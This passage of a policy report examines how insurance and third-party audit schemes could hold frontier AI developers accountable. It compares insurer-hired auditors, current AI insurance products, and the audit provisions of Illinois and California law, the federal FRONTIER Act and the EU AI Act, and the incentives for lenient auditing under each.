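Even so, cover like Sherlock's avoids a weakness of reputation and lawsuits, because the theft itself triggers the claim and nobody has to prove that the auditor was careless or dishonest. Suppose an unsafe AI system has a 25% chance of failing publicly, but outsiders trace only one failure in five to the auditor. The chance of exposure is then 5%, and the auditor needs $40 million at stake. If the auditor must pay whenever the system fails publicly, $8 million is enough.

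### Letting an insurer hire the auditor

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed in 2002 that instead of hiring auditors themselves, companies buy insurance that compensates investors for losses caused by false accounts. The insurer would choose and pay the auditor. *A proposed corporate governance reform* (Ronen, 2006) adds that companies would publish both the amount of cover and the premium. A lot of cover at a low premium would make a company look trustworthy, and companies that couldn't get it would have to explain why.

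An insurer wants an accurate audit because it can lose money if the auditor understates the risk. Suppose it sells $100 million of cover to a company whose accounts have a 3% chance of causing a total loss. The expected cost is $3 million a year. If the auditor puts the chance at 1%, the insurer may charge little more than $1 million and lose about $2 million a year on average.

Elizabeth Dole, an American senator, planned to take Ronen's idea to Congress in January 2003, according to The CFO's *The idea the SEC missed*. *The Economist* called it "the most elegant solution" in 2014, as quoted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform* (2014). But companies still hire their own auditors, so researchers cannot compare Ronen's system with the one it would replace.

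The Institute for Law & AI has published a similar argument about AI. Several recent bills would have governments license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own IVOs. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk.

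Developers would still choose their insurers, and could look for one that asked few questions. Unlike a lenient auditor, a lenient insurer has to pay for its mistakes, but only if the developer is legally responsible for the harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability.

### What AI insurers sell now

Insurers already sell cover for some AI failures, mostly to businesses that use AI. The table is based on *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* from IA Magazine.

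| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs below an agreed accuracy or error rate | Covers one defined use of the system |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false or inaccurate answers, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI risks, including those of agents | Up to $50 million per customer |
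| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium and large businesses using AI |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Excludes businesses that only use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT |
| HSB | Lawsuits over a business's use of AI | For small and medium businesses |

Munich Re's policy comes closest to guaranteeing a stated claim. If a mortgage-screening tool is supposed to err in no more than 2% of cases but errs in 5%, the customer can seek payment without showing who was at fault. But an error rate that a customer can measure every week is much easier to insure than the chance that an agent will one day attack another company.

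Some sellers assess risks without bearing most of the losses. Armilla AI sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, who pay the claims. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC planned to offer insurance, audits and certificates together, and that its investors included a co-founder of Anthropic. A buyer would need to know how much an assessor loses after a bad judgement, and what interest its owners have in the companies it assesses.

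Many ordinary business policies did not mention AI, so they were generally understood to cover it. But since January 2026, insurers have been able to use a standard form that excludes injuries and property damage from generative AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that asked regulators in 2026 to approve AI exclusions. One, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some of these insurers may never use the exclusions; AIG, for instance, says it has no current plans to.

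The largest developers cannot buy nearly as much insurance as they might need. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Anthropic warned investors that "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

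### Losses larger than an insurer's capital

An insurer can usually survive a few large claims because its other customers pay premiums and have no losses that year. But a flaw in one popular AI model could hit thousands of customers at once. Noema also published the objection that once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, any additional harm costs the developer nothing.

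Insurance can make an assessor honest even if it covers only part of a disaster's losses. A stake of $300 million is well above the $40 million in the earlier example, but it would give the insurer too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Society would save $500 million on average, but an insurer with $300 million at stake would save only $1.5 million. If the safeguard cost $10 million, the insurer would not find it worth demanding.

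Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, suggests that AI developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then pay for its rivals' accidents and so have a reason to insist that they be careful. American nuclear operators have such a mutual, and their insurers inspect plants and rate their safety. A mutual of AI developers would have to protect each member's trade secrets from fierce competitors, and its members might all prefer a standard that suited them. Trout works at AIUC, which stands to gain from a larger insurance market, though the research came before that job.

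The government could cover losses above a set amount, as it does for nuclear accidents. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory public scheme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. CSIS also favours a government backstop for AI but warns against copying the nuclear one. The roughly one hundred reactors are at known sites, whereas a defective model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator.

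### Setting a price without past disasters

Insurers can price car insurance using millions of past claims, but they have seen no AI catastrophe. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points to the trouble insurers had with cyberattacks. Companies often kept attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

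Trout replies that insurers priced nuclear accidents quite well with very little data. They estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000 years. Trout adds that insurers can test an AI system cheaply, which they could not do with a reactor. Those tests can show that a model is easy to break, but not how often it will fail in normal use, which an insurer needs to know. A reactor also stays much the same for decades, while an AI developer may replace its model within months.

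The causes of AI-related losses can be as uncertain as their frequency. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn whether AI helped write the malware. If a hospital's AI agent orders the wrong drug, the developer may blame the hospital's instructions and the hospital may blame the model. Policy wording can also cause disputes. CSIS describes advice to companies to check how their policies define a "user", because an AI agent that acts on its own may not count as one.

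Trout would make developers liable for certain catastrophes even without proof of negligence. Insurers could then spend less arguing about fault and more on prevention. American employers became responsible for workplace injuries under such a rule in the 1910s, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better technology contributed. The rule would not settle whether an AI system caused the harm.

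### Pricing risk without reducing it

Cyber insurers often relied on customers' own answers to security questionnaires. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, so a company that improved its security might save nothing. Insurers that wanted closer inspections risked losing customers to rivals with simpler forms. The same pressure made garages lenient, and having capital at risk did not remove it for insurers.

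Insurers could also save money by reducing lawsuits instead of harm. After cyberattacks, some insurers supplied lawyers who limited what investigators wrote down or shared, for fear that the victims would use it in court. That made it harder for anyone to learn which safeguards had failed. Trout accepts this criticism and wants laws that require companies to disclose more.

In Trout's view, cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on some basic protections, such as two-factor authentication for employees. Even a crude premium can discourage risk if it rises with the amount of AI a company deploys. But an insurer can set that premium without anyone examining the model, so compulsory insurance could make developers pay more for risk without producing any new evidence about safety.

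CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organizations (IVOs) because insurers cannot see how their customers use AI. Insurers would then depend on the auditors that AI Frontiers hopes insurance could replace. The two ideas are compatible if the insurer hires the IVO and pays claims when the IVO is wrong. A hospital choosing a chatbot would still learn little from proof that the developer was insured unless it also knew which failures the policy covered, how much the insurer could lose, and what the IVO had tested.

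## What do the new AI audit laws require, and what do they leave to the market?

From 2028, Illinois will make the largest AI developers pay for a yearly audit. California will designate expert auditors and register everyone who sells certain kinds of AI audit, but will not require developers to hire one. A bill in Congress would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to judge whether the very largest developers' precautions are good enough. In each case, private firms do the checking, and the developer normally chooses the firm.

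### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves aren't accountable to the public. Under their proposal, the government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

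Suppose the government decides that medical chatbots may recommend a dangerous dose in no more than one conversation in a million. One regulator might monitor live conversations, while another might test each new version on simulated patients. They would compete for developers' business, so whichever found the cheaper way to meet the target would gain customers. A regulator could also gain customers by being lenient with developers, as New York's garages were with drivers. To prevent this, the government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

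Officials could measure dosing errors fairly easily, but setting a target for catastrophes is harder. A model that has never caused one may be safe, or nobody may have seriously tried to misuse it yet.

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han study how governments should reward private regulators. In their mathematical model, developers and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies are most successful. Giving regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch can fail because developers learn how closely their regulator checks and adjust their behaviour.

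Suppose careful checking costs a regulator $300,000 more than careless checking, and developers cut corners only when their regulator is careless. If the government pays a $1 million bounty for catching a developer that cuts corners, a careful regulator never collects it, because its clients behave well. Regulators therefore stop being careful, and developers start cutting corners.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. A careful regulator then keeps $700,000 of the $1 million after paying for the extra checks. A careless one misses its clients' failures, and if the government discovers half of these, it earns $500,000 on average. If the government discovers fewer than 30% of the failures, the careless regulator again earns more than the careful one. So the reward works only if somebody checks the regulators,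 as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

### Illinois requires an audit of the developer's own promises

California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill, and the House voted 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

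The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether it has followed the framework and met related duties, such as publishing a report on each new model.

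The framework has to explain how the developer decides that a model might be dangerous, but the law does not set the threshold. If a developer promises to test for biological risks with a short quiz and gives every model that quiz, the auditor can report full compliance even if the quiz is useless. Auditors of large platforms in Europe had the same problem when they adopted the platforms' own definitions.

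Checking a developer's promises can still be valuable. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough power. An auditor who did this well could discover, for example, that a sales manager overrules the safety team.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor can still lose its quasi-rent by writing a harsh one. The law does not require developers to change auditors periodically or explain why they replaced one. It also does not expressly stop an auditor from selling consulting to a developer it audits.

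The Illinois law gives auditors a right to all "materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. It does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model itself, so a developer might dispute whether an auditor is entitled to them. To protect its secrets, the developer can stop auditors from taking notes or keeping copies. That makes leaks less likely, but it could make a bad audit hard to detect later because there might be no working papers to inspect. Inspectors caught the accounting firm BF Borgers by reading its working papers.

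The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive the redacted version. The developer may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. Because the deadline runs from the day the developer receives the report, a developer that dismissed an auditor shortly before the work was finished might have nothing from that auditor to publish, though it would still need another auditor's report that year.

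The Illinois General Assembly capped fines at $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, an AAL-2 audit would cost about as much as the maximum first fine, so the fine alone might not persuade a reluctant developer to buy a thorough audit. Because developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, they have a reason to prefer an auditor who is lenient about whether they "substantially complied", the standard on which the auditor must report.

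Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect these fines. But the state's emergency management agency can itself charge developers $1,000 a day for missing or false disclosure statements. The law does not license auditors, provide for anyone to repeat their work, or set a penalty for signing a false report. An auditor who lied might still break other laws, such as fraud laws.

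### California regulates auditors but does not require audits

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a process for designating the most expert auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors.

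Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs. It must consider their technical expertise, how they manage conflicts of interest and whether the companies they assess control them. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over false statements in its reports or poor cybersecurity.

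An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency may struggle to tell which rates are reasonable, since contracts between evaluators and developers are confidential. If it used the rule to ban cheap first audits, it could make incumbents' future fees more valuable, as DeAngelo's model of low-balling predicts.

The most disputed part of SB 813 was what a developer would gain from hiring one of these bodies. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how this changed as lawmakers amended the bill. An early version gave developers an affirmative defence, so a developer sued over an injury could defeat the claim by showing that its model had been certified at the time. A later version created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to disprove. Lawmakers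 then dropped this protection too. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

Suppose a developer expects to face $20 million in such claims. A certificate that defeated them all would be worth $20 million however little work the auditor had done, so the developer would have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, a judge or jury can consider the quality of the audit, and a thorough one should help the developer more. But that help is uncertain, so developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit than they would if a certificate guaranteed protection.

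The law also became narrower. According to the California Assembly's *SB 813*, an earlier version covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks on whether an AI system obeyed state law. The final definition covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A team testing whether a model could help design a virus might therefore fall outside both California laws.

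AB 1405 applies to audits under the same definition. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts these audits must register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must list their qualifications and describe their methods, but they do not have to pass a test, and the state will not endorse them.

Its rules on independence are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not assess their own work, so a firm that designed a company's safety controls can't audit them. Former employees of the company who had an important role in the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors may not look for a job with the company during the audit. They can take one as soon as it ends, although earlier drafts would have made them wait a year.

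The auditor must tell the client about anything it could not examine and any important gaps in its evidence. It must also keep its supporting documents for ten years, which would help anyone who later investigated the audit. But the report goes to the client, who does not have to publish it, so the public may know who the auditors are but not what they found.

Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. But the agency relies partly on complaints, and New York's experience with hiring tools suggests that few people will complain about audits they never see.

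Licensed accountants satisfy the law's requirements on independence and reports if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids making them follow two sets of rules, but the profession's standards were written mainly for other kinds of work.

### The FRONTIER Act would judge whether precautions are adequate

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors took the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

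The House referred the bill to two committees on the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

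The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two kinds of check. The first is a yearly compliance audit, worded much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A heavily funded start-up with few sales could therefore need a federal audit but not an Illinois one.

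As in Illinois, the auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework. But the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so it would be harder for a developer to pass by promising very little. The auditor would have an explicit right to access staff and systems as well as documents. If the developer redacted the published report, it would have to send the department an unredacted copy.

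The second check would apply only to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO to assess whether its precautions against catastrophe were adequate, including for models it used internally. In the earlier example, the IVO would assess whether a biology quiz was good enough, while the compliance auditor would check whether the developer had given it to its models.

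At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back or soften a bad report before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. If the IVO later learned that a favourable conclusion no longer held, it would have to report that within a week. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to stop using the model.

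The developer would publish a redacted version of each report. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge redactions they thought excessive. That would give readers some protection they lack in Illinois, where no official has to see what the developer removed.

### When an IVO would lose its licence

The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO could also lose its licence if it lost its independence from the AI industry or relied on obsolete methods.

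This rule resembles the reward that Bova and colleagues recommend, because an IVO would keep its income unless officials found that it had missed something. It could also discourage an IVO from giving a false pass to please one client, because losing its licence would mean losing every client. An IVO with five equally valuable clients would expect to lose money by giving one of them a false pass if the chance of losing its licence as a result were above 20%.

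That chance could be much lower in practice. The bill defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To show that an IVO was wrong, officials might have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, and experts might disagree for years. Officials might also hesitate to close one of only two or three IVOs, because its clients would have few alternatives.

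The department could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, which is the closest thing to a back-check in any of the American laws and bills. But it would not have to order any new assessments, choose them at random or use a different IVO, so how well they deterred careless work would depend on the officials in charge.

The bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the injured person would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost billions of dollars in an AI cyberattack could recover nothing from an IVO that had carelessly approved the model. The protection might persuade small evaluators to take on dangerous work, but it would leave loss of the licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

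Developers would face larger fines than in Illinois, up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A developer that went 100 days without a required IVO could owe $100 million.

The sponsors seem to have expected a shortage of IVOs. Developers would not have to hire one until a year after the department first licensed an IVO with capacity for a client, so if none qualified, no developer would need an assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report every year on how many IVOs existed, what kept others from entering the market and whether the existing IVOs were independent of the AI industry. IVOs may struggle to be independent when the only companies required to hire them are the industry's largest. The department would write rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest, but the bill does not require anyone other than the developer to pay.

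Congress could instead let evaluators work without a licence. New evaluators could then enter the market quickly, but officials would lack the most direct way to remove careless ones. Developers would be the evaluators' customers, so they have an interest in how closely the government supervises evaluators.

### European rules on outside evaluation

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. If they can't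 find an evaluator, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Most leading Western developers signed at least the safety part of the code, but Meta refused.

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access from the developer. These experts do not depend on the developer for the job. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

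### The safeguards compared

In the table, "None" means that the law, bill or code does not provide for the safeguard, though other laws may still apply.

| Safeguard | Illinois law | California laws | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Audits start in 2028 | IVO criteria due by 2028; registration compulsory from 2029 | Not passed | Not passed | In force; the code is voluntary |
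| Who selects the auditor | Developer | Audited company, if it wants an audit | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer; the Commission can also appoint experts |
| Who pays | Developer; fee can't depend on the result | Audited company may pay; an IVO's fee can't depend on the result | Developer; fee can't depend on the result | Developer hires the IVO; department would write rules on funding | Code does not specify |
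| Independence | No financial interest on either side | No conflicting interests; no auditing one's own work; limits on job changes | No financial interest on either side | Independence from the AI industry | Evaluators must be independent |
| Access | Necessary materials | No right of access; auditor reports any gaps | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Same, and the IVO reports any limits | Adequate access for evaluators |
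| Back-checks | None | None | None | Department can order a repeat | Commission can run its own evaluation |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | None; report goes to the client | Summary and redacted report; department gets the full text | Same, and officials can challenge redactions | Summary where needed to reduce serious risks |
| Oversight of auditors | None | Removal from the register or loss of IVO status | None | Licensing | None |
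| Penalty for a wrong audit | None | Removal and possible referral to the Attorney General | None | Loss of licence; immunity from most lawsuits | None |

None of these schemes combines the changes tested in Gujarat. None would assign auditors to developers at random or require developers to pay into a central fund used to hire auditors. Lawmakers have mostly regulated the contract between the developer and its auditor, for example by banning fees that depend on results. The FRONTIER Act's IVO scheme does the most to make an auditor's future depend on whether its audits were accurate, but it is also the furthest from taking effect.

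### Supporters, critics and future auditors

In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophe and give developers clear rules by focusing on the largest companies. A single national standard would also replace differing state laws. BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, reports that the bill would override state laws that impose new audit, risk-disclosure or incident-reporting duties on AI developers. If Congress passed it, Illinois's audit might therefore never take place, though the federal compliance audit would be similar.

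State leaders don't think states should wait. StateScoop quotes Illinois Governor JB Pritzker as saying that states must protect people because the federal government is "unwilling to step in". Newsom wants strong national rules as well as California's own.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed a national standard based on the rules that California, New York and Illinois largely share. Similar rules in every state would save developers money. They would also suit a developer that would rather have an auditor check whether it keeps its promises than have an independent verification organization (IVO) decide whether those promises are good enough.

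Critics say the federal proposals don't go far enough. A safety group said that an earlier draft from June, which would have overridden state laws for three years, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Without such records, an auditor who arrives months after a decision may find only the developer's later explanation of it.

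The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company's staff would miss, but identifies a more basic difficulty: it is still hard to design tests that measure what assessors want to know. Licensing or registering auditors can keep out dishonest ones, but it does not improve the tests that honest auditors use.

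Several groups that want these laws, or are likely to influence how they work, could gain from them. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, as the bill's source, which usually means the group that proposed it. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research already do similar work and could apply to become IVOs. Accounting firms could easily join California's register because it has separate rules for them, and they already perform most audits of large platforms in Europe. Companies that sell both insurance and audits could also gain customers.

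Groups that hope to sell audits have reason to favour rules that create demand for audits, and less reason to favour back-checks that could expose their mistakes. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, and some supporters have less to gain, such as the Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor that wrote to California lawmakers in support of both bills.

### What officials could still add

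California's agency can strengthen its scheme without a new law. SB 813 lists only the minimum the agency must consider when deciding who qualifies as an IVO, so the agency could also favour auditors that let a second party repeat part of their work. Under AB 1405, it can adopt further independence standards, such as a waiting period before auditors take jobs with former clients, though accountants could keep following their own rules. The working groups advising the agency on SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so the companies that auditors will examine can influence the criteria.

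In 2025 the agency estimated that running the register under an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, the same sum would pay for roughly five to ten AAL-2 audits. The public might learn more about auditors' accuracy if the state spent some of that money on repeating a few of their tests, but lawmakers would have to authorise that use of the registration fees.

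Illinois officials have less room to act because the law does not task them with approving auditors. They can recommend changes in a yearly report to lawmakers, starting by January 2029, a year after the audit requirement begins. Other states may choose a different design. Virginia, for example, asked a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible, according to the policy-tracking service PRIA.
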